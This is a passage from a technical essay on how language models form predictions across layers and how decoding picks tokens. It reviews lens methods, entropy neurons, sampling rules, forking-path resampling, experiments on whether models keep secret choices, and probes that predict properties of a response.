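where the right-hand side is the slope of the best-fitting line. A simple case shows how this can fail. Let $h$ be close to 0 nine times out of ten and close to 1 otherwise, and let the later layers square it. Switching $h$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. The slope of $h^2$, however, is $2h$, which averages about 0.2, so the Jacobian lens would register a fifth of the effect. On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrink as the layer gets closer to the output.

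The theorem also reduces the difference between a causal lens and a correlational one. If hidden states were exactly bell-shaped, the average Jacobian would itself be a regression. The main remaining difference would be that the tuned lens predicts the next token, while the Jacobian lens predicts the average of the present and later final states.

Noise in the early layers could also mean that those layers contain nothing that can be put into words. The Anthropic researchers could not rule out either explanation with the lens itself, so they ran a test that doesn't use it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a blend of two country names' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to the representation of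 one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. The Jacobian lens starts to give sensible words at the same depth, so the change there is probably not just an artefact of the lens.

### From common words to the right word

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) cut Wikipedia paragraphs at random points and used tuned lenses to record the top-ranked next token after each layer of four open models. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those common first guesses had changed by the last layer. First guesses from outside the thousand most common tokens changed almost every time. The researchers call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

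Some tokens settle in much earlier layers than others. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, when the model was about to write a determiner such as "the", that word first became the top-ranked prediction around layer 5. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. Early-exit systems use this difference by skipping the remaining layers once a prediction looks settled.

On multiple-choice questions, the model refines its prediction in two steps. The valid answer letters rise to the top in the first half of the network, and the second half ranks them. Gupta and colleagues checked this without the lens, using activation patching. They took the hidden state from a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter if they inserted it at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they inserted it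 at a late one. The lens had predicted the layer where this switch happens well in three of the four models, but not in Llama3-8B.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained lenses of the same type on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They focused mainly on the correction matrix, whose strongest directions indicate which part of the hidden state the lens draws on, and measured how much these directions change from one layer to the next. The similarity between neighbouring layers rises, levels off and then falls, so they divided the network into three phases. The table gives the share of positions where each lens already ranks the model's final token first.

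| Phase | Share of depth | Trained lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 19.8% | 20% rising to 35% | about 1% |
| Middle | 59.0% | rising to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Late | 21.2% | higher still | 30–50% |

In the early phase, layers add new directions to the hidden states, and several candidates for the next token can already be read from them. In the middle phase, one candidate gains a lead over the others. In the late phase, the layers' updates grow up to ten times larger, concentrate on a few directions and align with the unembedding matrix, so the logit lens begins to work. Deeper models have a longer middle phase, but their early and late phases have roughly the same number of layers as in shallower models.

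The exact boundaries depend partly on the method, which picks one turning point in each half of the curve and so always produces three phases. The trained lens's accuracy rises smoothly through all three phases. Lombardo and colleagues also note that their evidence is correlational, since they did not intervene on any model.

Gupta and colleagues report that later layers replace roughly 60 to 80% of early top guesses. The 20 to 40% that survive are close to the 20 to 35% that Lombardo and colleagues report, although Lombardo's group emphasizes how early the final token appears and Gupta's emphasizes how often the early guess is wrong. Some of these early successes are easy, because the ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of ordinary text and the hidden state after one layer already encodes the current word, which narrows down what can follow.

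It is less clear that the network "guesses" anything in its first layers. A lens trained to copy the output will fall back on common words whenever the hidden state contains little information about that output, so the guesses may come from the lens. Gupta and colleagues tested this by retraining a lens with the influence of "the" on the training loss cut a thousandfold. "The" was still the second most frequent top guess in the early layers, so the pattern is unlikely to be purely a training artefact. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominate the early layers instead. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens failing at those depths, since a lens that ranks tokens almost at random will mostly pick rare ones, which number in the tens of thousands.

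Gupta and colleagues found that when Pythia-6.9B correctly completed a fact with a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Single-token answers emerged around layer 15. The researchers suggest that the first token of a long answer may take more layers because the model also has to anticipate the rest of it. The comparison can't establish this, because answers that take several tokens may be rarer names that are harder to recall. When the models recalled a wrong fact, long answers no longer needed more layers than short ones. A simpler explanation for the third token's early arrival is that little else follows "New York" in an answer about the Statue of Liberty.

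### A side task in the middle layers

The tuned-lens studies track only the next token. The Jacobian lens gives a different picture of the same middle layers, and the difference is clearest when a model is copying text and the next token is obvious.

The Anthropic researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens at "ook", the middle piece of "crookedly". Intermediate layers gave "fruit", "thoughts", "imagine" and "focused", and "orange" topped the list over a range of layers. In the last few layers the list switched to "edly", the piece the model was about to write.

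In another run, the instruction was to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same position, the list went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine", then to "seven", and in the last layers to the next token. So the network had done the calculation in order, in the layers above an unrelated word fragment, and none of this showed in the text. In a related experiment, the instruction was to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, the list included "forty" and near misses such as 39 and 41.

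The target concept almost never appeared when the prompt gave no instruction about it. It appeared in a substantial share of trials when the model was told to think about it, and larger models generally did better. It also appeared, though less often, when the model was told to ignore it.

Across ordinary text, the lens's top words rarely match the model's next token in the first third of the network. The match improves slowly through the middle, then jumps in the last few layers, starting about 92% of the way through. Lombardo and colleagues' trained lens already ranks the model's next token first at about half of positions by the end of their middle phase. These findings are compatible because a lens trained to find the next token can decode it in the middle layers, even though the words that the state most strongly promotes on average, now or later in the text, are often about something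 else.

In the fruit experiment, "orange" reflects the model's instructions and never appears in the copied sentence. The Jacobian lens lists words that the state tends to make the model write in some context, so a listed word may not appear in the current continuation.

### The last layers set the confidence

The final layers also adjust how much probability the leading token gets. Much of the early work on this studied individual neurons, the units in the feed-forward steps. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found that from about halfway through GPT-2-medium, more and more neurons raise the scores of a coherent group of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. At the very end, neurons that lower the scores of such a group become much more common. These neurons are most active when the next token belongs to the group they suppress,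 and the researchers suggest that they keep the earlier predictions from becoming overconfident.

They also found a neuron in the last layer with some of the largest weights in the model but almost no direct effect on the relative scores of tokens. Weight decay penalises large weights, so training probably would not keep them unless they were useful. When the researchers fixed this neuron's activation at higher values, the scale factor in the final normalisation rose sharply. The order of the candidates barely changed, but the entropy of the next-token distribution went up, meaning the model became less certain. They named such units entropy neurons.

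Entropy neurons, mentioned earlier, write to directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores, but they can still affect the logits through normalisation. Suppose the toy model's final vector has a third number, initially 0, that the unembedding matrix ignores, and normalisation rescales every vector to the length of (1.0, 0.5, 0), which is about 1.12. If an entropy neuron adds 1.94 to the third number, the vector becomes twice as long, and normalisation halves it to about (0.5, 0.25, 0.97). This halves all four logits.

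| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| night | 2.5 | .53 | 1.25 | .40 |
| light | 2.0 | .32 | 1.0 | .31 |
| day | 1.0 | .12 | 0.5 | .19 |
| cat | −0.5 | .03 | −0.25 | .09 |

"Night" is still the most likely token, but by a smaller margin, and the entropy rises from about 1.5 to 1.8 bits. Setting the temperature to 2 in the decoding step, which divides every logit by two, would have exactly the same effect.

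In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether neurons affect the model's loss through the normalisation's scale. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in loss, first normally and then with the scale held fixed. In GPT-2-small, fixing the scale made little difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, in some cases nearly all. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

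Entropy neurons seem to hedge against confident mistakes. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2-small 100-token passages followed by exact repeats, which are very predictable. Holding one entropy neuron at its usual level during the repeat cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been restraining the model's confidence. In ordinary text, it slightly raises the loss when the model is right and lowers it a lot when the model is confidently wrong. In one case, the model was sure that "Mes" would continue as "otherapy", and the neuron reduced the loss from that mistake.

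The same study found token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. When a model has little information about the next token, general word frequencies are a good fallback, and these neurons move the prediction towards or away from them. Surprisingly, one such neuron in Pythia-410M brings the output closer to real word frequencies by suppressing common tokens, apparently because the model otherwise predicts them more often than they occur.

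Later tests support the account of entropy neurons. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base and post-trained models in the Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Mistral families and reports largely the same entropy neurons in both. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides the most direct test. Disabling the top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. Disabling them in a version of the model without layer normalisation changed neither, as expected if they act only through normalisation. Work from 2024 found that attention heads that copy repeated text drive some entropy neurons, and *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether these neurons regulate copying from the prompt.

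This adjustment, like everything else the last layer adds, can affect later text only through the chosen token. A lens applied one layer earlier would not show it.

### What a list of words leaves out

A lens can only output tokens from the vocabulary, so a concept that takes several tokens to write has no entry of its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of these methods, lists this as a limit of all three. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 Jacobian-lens directions are active at a typical position. Together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states beyond what random directions would explain. Much of the rest seems to concern syntax and bookkeeping.

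A word's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence about what the network has computed. The Anthropic researchers gave the model a passage that called for an adjective next, and asked either for the next word or for its part of speech. "Adjective" appeared in the lens's lists only when they asked for the part of speech. But the model also supplied an adjective when asked for the next word, so it used the grammatical information without the label appearing in the lists.

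Lenses also read one column at a time, although later layers can fetch information from other columns. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma" and stops just before the second "plasma". The model predicted the word correctly, but the logit lens ranked it first only in the very last layers. Someone looking only at the final column would conclude that the model lacked the information until then, even though the first "plasma" had been available in its own column all along.

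Like a probe, a lens can recover information that the network does not use. To test whether the network uses it, researchers swap one Jacobian-lens direction for another and check whether the output changes.

The Jacobian lens is hard to use as evidence about later text mainly because its averaging mixes a state's effect on the next token with its effects on all later ones, and weights them unevenly. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that averaging over positions favours directions whose effects persist from token to token and stay similar across contexts. This bias may be weak, especially near the output, but it makes the lens somewhat more likely to show lasting themes, such as the topic of a text, than a specific word planned for a specific place. The Anthropic researchers tried a version that counts only effects on the present position, and report that their qualitative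 results held. This supports the method, but it also means that the lists cannot be taken as evidence about later tokens in particular.

To find which pairs of positions contribute most to the lens, Yan and colleagues computed how strongly a small change at one position affects the final state at the other. A small minority of pairs carried most of the effect. Many of these joined a position to itself or to a close neighbour, especially in later layers, so they concern the next token or the few after it. Others involved a few special positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. Building the lens from only the 10 to 20% of positions with the strongest effects made it better at surfacing correct intermediate concepts. Yan and colleagues then tried to split the lens into one part for imminent tokens and one for concepts by keeping or removing the pairs that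 join a position to itself, but each change strengthened or weakened both abilities together.

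## What the decoding step decides

The network's computation ends with the logits. In the four-word example, "night" has a probability of .53, "light" .32, "day" .12 and "cat" .03. A short program with no learned parameters then picks one of them.

### Rules for picking a token

Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring token, so here it picks "night" every time. This doesn't always produce the most probable text. Suppose the most likely word after "night" has a probability of .2 and the most likely word after "light" has .6. The most probable two-word continuation starting with "night" then has a probability of .53 × .2 ≈ .11, and the one starting with "light" has .32 × .6 ≈ .19. Greedy decoding misses the "light" continuation because it uses only one set of logits at a time. Hydari and Iqbal add that greedy text can become repetitive.

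Most chat systems sample instead, usually after reshaping the probabilities. Temperature divides every logit by a number $T$ before softmax. At $T=0.5$ the four logits double to 5, 4, 2 and −1, which widens the gaps and raises the probability of "night" to .70.

Other rules cut off the unlikely tokens. In a real vocabulary, tens of thousands of tokens have tiny probabilities that can add up to a noticeable share of the total. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p ranks tokens from most to least probable and keeps the fewest from the top whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the highest probability. The decoder then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.

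| Rule | night | light | day | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | .53 | .32 | .12 | .03 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | .70 | .26 | .04 | .00 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | .55 | .33 | .12 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | .62 | .38 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | .55 | .33 | .12 | 0 |
| Mask: three-letter words only | 0 | 0 | .82 | .18 |

Top-k and min-p keep the same words here, but the number min-p keeps depends on the model's confidence. If a temperature of 0.5 sharpens the distribution first, min-p also drops "day", while top-k still keeps three words.

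The last row shows a format mask. Software that needs valid JSON, a strict data format, sets the logit of every token that would break the format to minus infinity. A programmer wrote this rule, but it doesn't account for later tokens either. Suppose the format requires "night" or "light" followed by "bulb". The mask allows both first words, the decoder picks "night" 62% of the time, and the mask then forces "bulb". If the model gives "bulb" a probability of .01 after "night" and .5 after "light", then without the mask, only about 3% of the texts it writes in this format would begin with "night".

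Cutoffs also limit what an experimenter can observe. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) asked two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, yes-or-no questions about records in their prompts. The decoding rule removed the false answer in 357 of 480 cases for Gemma and 449 of 480 for Qwen. Where the false answer remained possible, about one sampled answer in five was false. Some of these false answers appeared even though the model had scored the true answer higher, so a single output does not show which answer the model ranked first.

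### Sampling as added noise

Computers usually sample with one random number. The four probabilities divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, with "night" running up to .53, "light" up to .85, "day" up to .97 and "cat" up to 1. If the random number is .60, the computer picks "light". The number comes from a deterministic algorithm that starts from a seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed and all other conditions therefore reproduces the same text.

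A second method, the Gumbel trick, gives exactly the same probabilities and makes the role of chance easier to see. For each token $i$, it draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and adds the noise $g_i=-\ln(-\ln u_i)$ to the token's logit. It then picks the token with the largest sum.

| Token | Logit | Random number | Noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| night | 2.5 | .30 | −0.19 | 2.31 |
| light | 2.0 | .80 | 1.50 | **3.50** |
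| day | 1.0 | .50 | 0.37 | 1.37 |
| cat | −0.5 | .90 | 2.25 | 1.75 |

The trick works because it amounts to a race between alarm clocks. The quantity $-\ln u_i$ behaves like a random waiting time with an average of 1, and dividing it by $e^{z_i}$ gives a clock that rings at the rate $e^{z_i}$. Since

$$z_i+g_i=-\ln\!\left(\frac{-\ln u_i}{e^{z_i}}\right),$$

the largest sum belongs to the clock that rings first. When independent clocks ring at different rates, each one's chance of being first is its own rate divided by the total of all the rates. For "night" that is 12.18 out of 22.90, or .53, which is the softmax probability.

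Temperature only scales the noise, because $z_i/T+g_i$ and $z_i+T g_i$ are largest for the same token. With the random numbers in the table, "light" is still chosen at temperature 0.5, with a score of 2.75 to 2.41. At 0.25, "night" is chosen, with a score of 2.45 to 2.38. At zero the noise disappears, which leaves greedy decoding.

Someone could draw the random numbers for a thousand decoding steps before writing the prompt. The continuation would then be a fixed function of the prompt and those numbers, which would have no connection to the subject of the text. The decoding step therefore adds randomness but no knowledge of the continuation.

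The pick can still strongly affect what follows. Suppose the moth burns in 90% of the continuations after "light" and 10% of those after "night". Under top-p 0.8, the chance that it burns is .62 × .1 + .38 × .9 ≈ .40 before the pick. Afterwards it is .1 if the pick was "night" and .9 if it was "light", because the chosen word feeds into every later column. Even speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check, has to produce text consistent with this token-by-token process.

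### Why temperature zero can still vary

Logits cannot be divided by zero, so software decodes greedily when the temperature is set to zero. This removes the random draw, but users of commercial services can still get different answers to the same prompt.

Rounding is one reason the same prompt can produce different answers even when the decoding step always picks the token with the highest logit. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider processes many users' prompts together, and the mix of prompts in a batch can change how the hardware groups its sums. This shifts the logits slightly, which changes the chosen token only when the top two are nearly tied. A long answer has many positions where that can happen, and after one token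 changes, every later pass works from a different text.

Hydari and Iqbal also list changes in numerical precision, model version and request routing. Sometimes the prompt itself differs because an application inserts retrieved documents or stored memories that the user doesn't see.

### Tokens that change the outcome

To measure how much individual picks matter in real text, researchers freeze an answer at some token, let the model finish it many times and record how the completions end. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with GPT-3.5 on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They first generated one answer greedily. At each of its tokens they took up to ten candidates with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 completions from each, and a second model extracted the final answers. The outcome distribution at position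 $t$ is then

$$o_t=\sum_w p(w)\,o_{t,w}$$

where $p(w)$ is the probability of candidate $w$ and $o_{t,w}$ is the mix of final answers that follows it. The moth calculation above has the same form. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens and cost about $2.

One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most common outcome was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", the start of Mia Sara, who was born on the same day five years earlier. After that, the distribution became concentrated on the wrong answer. Completions with "Robin" at that position ended very differently.

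The share of answers with at least one such sudden shift ranged from 0% on a coin-flip puzzle to 63% on a task of joining the last letters of four names. It was 43% on general-knowledge questions and about 30% on mathematical word problems. Some shifts came at ordinary tokens. In one word problem, the final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or "by".

Thirty completions give only a rough measurement. If half of all possible completions end in answer B, the share in a sample of 30 is typically off by about 9 percentage points, so the curve fluctuates from token to token even when the true share stays the same. The typical error falls to 3.5 points with 200 completions and 1.6 with 1,000.

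Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, therefore ran a much larger version with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size. On 100 multiple-choice questions, they generated 200 completions for each candidate, at every token for Llama and every sentence for the DeepSeek model, 1.77 billion tokens in total. For two questions, they generated up to 1,000 per candidate. The differences between repeated measurements shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of completions, as sampling theory predicts.

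With the noise reduced, the distribution of outcomes stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches and then jumped, sometimes at a single token. Much of the sensitivity to individual tokens seen in smaller samples was therefore measurement error, but the larger jumps were real. The jumps were also local, so resampling Llama's answers every 16 tokens instead of every 4 more than doubled the error near them. The researchers developed a statistical model that detects jumps and smooths the stretches between them. It made 30 completions about as informative as 100, but did not help at the largest jumps. The experiments cover only two small models and short answers to multiple-choice questions, so longer, open-ended text may behave differently.

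A flat stretch in the share of completions that end in B can mean different things. If 95% end in B from the first token on, the prompt nearly determines the answer, but the model may not work it out until just before writing it. If the split stays at 60 to 40, the tokens written during that stretch have made little difference to the outcome, and later token choices will determine it.

In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues suggested that people usually plan a response to some degree before speaking, whereas language models "truly decide what to say next on the fly". This is right about a single sampled run, where the decoder may choose between "Mia" and "Robin" at random, outside the network. The greedy answer they analysed involved no random choice, so the prompt alone determined "Mia". In either case, the hidden states before the name could have contained facts about both actresses and even material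 for two different endings. We can tell from a jump which token settled the outcome, but not how much of the later answer the network had already prepared.

### Choices the model never writes down

A stricter test is to ask the model to choose something and keep it secret. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, used Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. If the human gives up, the chatbot names its object. If the human then asks it to generate that reply again, it sometimes names a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues argue that this could not happen if the chatbot had picked an object at the start. They describe it as keeping a set of possible objects that shrinks with every answer, but explicitly take no position on whether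 the network represents that set.

*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the game into a classroom demonstration. It compares the chatbot to the "surprise version" of Twenty Questions described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, which starts with no object and has one emerge from the questions.

Shkolnikov explains why a run cannot have its own secret choice. Suppose a prompt asks the model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run that reaches "DONE" has the same tokens and therefore the same hidden states, apart from rounding. If one run later reveals option 3 and another option 7, the difference arose when the decoder picked the token that named the option.

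In Shkolnikov's experiments with Gemma and Qwen, the options the models revealed were spread over all ten. When the prompt assigned a secret option, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When Shkolnikov sampled a choice and wrote it into the earlier text, later answers followed it in about 99% of cases, so the models could keep to a choice once it was in the tokens.

This argument doesn't rule out a choice that is the same in every run. A model could arrive at "seven" whenever someone asks it to think of a number. In *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models a fixed exchange in which the model had already claimed to be thinking of an integer from 1 to 10. They then asked 200 times about each number whether it was the one. They reasoned that if a model had a number in mind and answered honestly, its ten rates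 of "yes" should add up to one. Seven models never answered "yes". The sums for the others ranged from 0.005 to 1.195, and they answered "yes" most often to the number seven. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, but its sum was 2.18 for the range 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20, so the first result was probably close to one by coincidence.

A sum near one is weak evidence of a choice. A model that had not chosen a number, but answered "yes" to each one a tenth of the time, would also have a sum of one. All the trials share the same opening text, so a real choice would have to be the same number each time, with a "yes" rate near one for that number and near zero for the others. The seven models that always answered "no" either had no number or did not use it when answering. Huang and colleagues think that such models estimate the chance that a human's guess is correct, which is low.

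Huang and colleagues also had two models imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games and GPT-4o in 173. But GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 158 games when every question named the object it was meant to imagine. Most of these failures therefore seem to come from mistakes in the comparisons, and are weak evidence of whether the model had chosen an object.

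In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model played a game in which it supposedly picked one of ten candidates in secret. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which candidate it had picked. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns when the candidates were numbers and 23% when they were entities such as animals. Luo and colleagues interpret these changes as drift in the model's internal belief.

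Shkolnikov disputes that reading. Every turn adds tokens, as does the question about the choice, so each answer comes from a new state, and a different answer need not mean that an earlier belief changed. In Shkolnikov's version of the game, the changes almost vanished once the prompt stated a choice. Shkolnikov's reading seems better here, since nothing shows that the model was ever committed to the first candidate it named. The changing answers are still evidence that the model didn't make a choice at the start and consult it at every turn, because that would have produced the same answer each time. But training can reduce the changes, so they aren't a fixed limit of the architecture. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its answers close to the first one, changes fell from 37% of turns to 14%.

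*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that a model that sees only the visible conversation cannot keep a secret word and answer consistently. If two words still fit the conversation, some letter guess requires a different reply for each. The model has only one distribution of replies for that conversation, so it cannot be right for both. The argument applies when the secret can differ between runs with the same conversation. It doesn't cover a model that always settles on "jazz" after the same opening. Such a model could work out "jazz" again at every turn and answer consistently, and a player who didn't know its habit could not tell that it hadn't stored the word.

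In one experiment, researchers had language models choose the secret word in Hangman, then copied the conversation several times after four turns. They asked one copy to reveal the word and asked the others about five candidates that fitted the letters so far, including the revealed word. Plain models confirmed only the revealed word in 2 to 12% of games. The rate rose to 82 to 98% when the software kept the model's hidden reasoning text from turn to turn, which standard chat interfaces delete. It was 76 to 100% when the model kept a short private note that it rewrote each turn. Both methods put the word into tokens that the model can read and the player can't.

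### A ceiling for anything read from a hidden state

If resampling gives inconsistent answers, no single choice fixed before the copies diverged determined them. The hidden states could still have contained several weighted candidates, a slight preference for one, or nothing relevant until the question arrived, and each of these could produce the same spread of answers. Telling them apart requires access to the network, for instance to read an unstated concept from its hidden states or swap it for another, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does.

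Outputs alone set a limit on how well a probe can predict completions. Suppose 60% of the completions from a fixed prompt end in answer B. The hidden states at the end of that prompt are the same in every run, and the ending also depends on random draws the decoder has not yet made. A probe that reads those states therefore cannot correctly predict the endings of more than 60% of runs on average. The best it can do is estimate the 60% itself. Averaging the share of the most common outcome over many prompts gives the ceiling for a whole test set. If a probe clearly exceeds that ceiling, it has had access to later tokens or the test contains a mistake.

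If 99% of completions end in B, the prompt almost determines the answer, and the hidden states contain enough information to predict it in principle. A middle layer might already encode the answer in a form that a linear probe can read, or the states might hold only the information the network needs to compute it 200 tokens later. The resampled completions could look the same in both cases.

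## What probes can predict about a response before it starts

Resampling measures how much a prompt determines the response, while a look-ahead probe measures how much of the response a simple predictor can infer from the hidden states.

Suppose a few thousand prompts each ask for a short story with an animal in it. For each prompt, a researcher runs the model and saves the hidden state above the last prompt token at every layer. The model then writes its story, and the researcher labels the saved states with the animal that appears in it, such as "fox". The researcher trains a probe to predict the label from the state and tests it on prompts not used in training. The model computes the state before it writes the first word of the story, so the probe can only use information available by then. The target can be a particular later token or, as here, a property of the whole response.

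Testing a probe on every layer and reporting the best test score overstates the result, because some layer will do well by luck. *Why2Speak* (2026), a paper about models that decide whether to act or hold back, avoids this by choosing the layer using only the training data.

### Tokens a few steps ahead

For *Future Lens* (2023), Koyena Pal and colleagues took hidden states from GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, as it processed ordinary text. From each state alone, they tried to predict the token the model would output next and the three after it. Their linear method estimates the top-layer state at the later position, and the model's own unembedding matrix turns that estimate into a token. Their other method inserts the state into the model's run on a short, unrelated prompt and lets the model continue from there. They wrote some of these prompts by hand and trained others, made of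 ten adjustable vectors, to reveal as much about later tokens as possible. The table gives each method's accuracy at its best layer.

| Method | Next token | One after | Two after | Three after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Transplant, handwritten prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Transplant, trained prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

The accuracies in the first column are high because a state near the top of the network already contains the model's next-token prediction. For later tokens, the trained prompt did best with states from the middle layers, and more than doubled the accuracy of a baseline that used only counts of adjacent tokens. All the figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text.

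Oddly, the handwritten prompts do better at longer distances, probably because the receiving run also gets the true tokens in between. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New York City". To test for "City", the researchers supplied "New York" along with the transplanted state, and a language model can often predict "City" from those two words alone. The linear method uses only the state, and its accuracy falls to 16% three tokens beyond the next. The 48% figure therefore measures what GPT-J's remaining layers can do with a state and the token that follows it, which is a much more powerful probe than a linear one.

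Chat assistants usually start as base models, which have only learned to continue text, and are then trained further on people's ratings of their answers. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, trained linear probes on layer 28 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, before and after this further training. The probes predicted later tokens more accurately in text that the tuned model generated than in text that the base model generated.

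The researchers attribute this to the tuned models' text being more predictable. The tuned models gave their top candidate an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. When a tuned model answered the same prompt 100 times, the most common sequence of ten words or word pieces appeared in 60 of the answers on average. Li and colleagues call these recurring phrases an implicit blueprint. But predictable text is easier for any method to predict, even one that doesn't use hidden states. The base model's states also predicted the tuned model's text better than the tuned model's states predicted the base model's, so the advantage seems to come from the text being predicted.

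### Six properties of a whole response

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) probed for properties of complete responses rather than single tokens. They used four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, and the corresponding base models. The models decoded greedily, so each prompt had only one response. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer.

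| Property | Prompts | Layers where probes did best |
|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | General questions and instructions | Middle |
| Number of reasoning steps | Maths problems | Middle |
| Animal in a story (one of four) | Requests for a story | Later |
| Multiple-choice answer (one of five) | Common-sense questions | Later |
| Whether the answer is correct | Medical and science questions | All but the first few |
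| Whether the model's stance on a claim matches the facts | True and false claims | All but the first few |

The researchers call the fifth property "answer confidence", but the probe's label is whether the answer was correct. Probes predicted length and step count less accurately from the final layers, which mostly help predict the next token.

The paper gives exact scores for the two numerical properties in Qwen2-7B. These are rank correlations, where 1 means the probe put the responses in exactly the right order and 0 means its order had no relation to the right one.

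| Model | Length, same dataset | Length, new dataset | Steps, same dataset | Steps, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct (chat) | .85 | .64 | .82 | .66 |
| Qwen2-7B (base) | .57 | .30 | .84 | .66 |

For the new-dataset columns, Dong and colleagues trained the probe on one set of prompts and tested it on another for the same task, such as training on school maths problems and testing on a different maths collection. The scores fell but stayed well above zero. For the four properties with fixed categories, the probes beat random guessing both within and across datasets. Larger models within a family gave better results, but size did not explain differences between families.

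The researchers also probed for the story animal and for correctness partway through responses. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. They suggest that a model begins with an overview, then concentrates on local wording, and finally has enough context to make the outcome clear.

The training data offers a simpler explanation. To get more examples, the researchers also cut responses off several tokens before the revealing word and used the states at the cut. The probes therefore trained on states from the start of responses and from just before the answer, and may do badly in the middle because states there differ from those used in training. If the test sets also included the cut-off responses, the main scores partly measure prediction from unfinished responses, which is probably easier than prediction from a prompt.

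In separate runs, Dong and colleagues asked the models to predict the length of their response or the animal in their story before writing it. Base models did no better than chance, and chat models did only slightly better, far behind the probes. The researchers conclude that the hidden states contain more information about the response than the models can report. This is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. The probes were trained on many labelled responses, while the models had little or no training on this task. Asking for a prediction also changes the prompt, so the model answers from different hidden states than the ones the probes read.

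### What the prompt alone gives away

Dong and colleagues count any non-trivial prediction from the prompt's hidden states as response planning. But a probe may succeed by using associations between the prompt and the response. If a prompt asks for a story set near a henhouse, the probe can predict "fox" from the setting alone. Similarly, a maths problem with many quantities usually takes more steps to solve, so a probe could predict the number of steps from the number of quantities.

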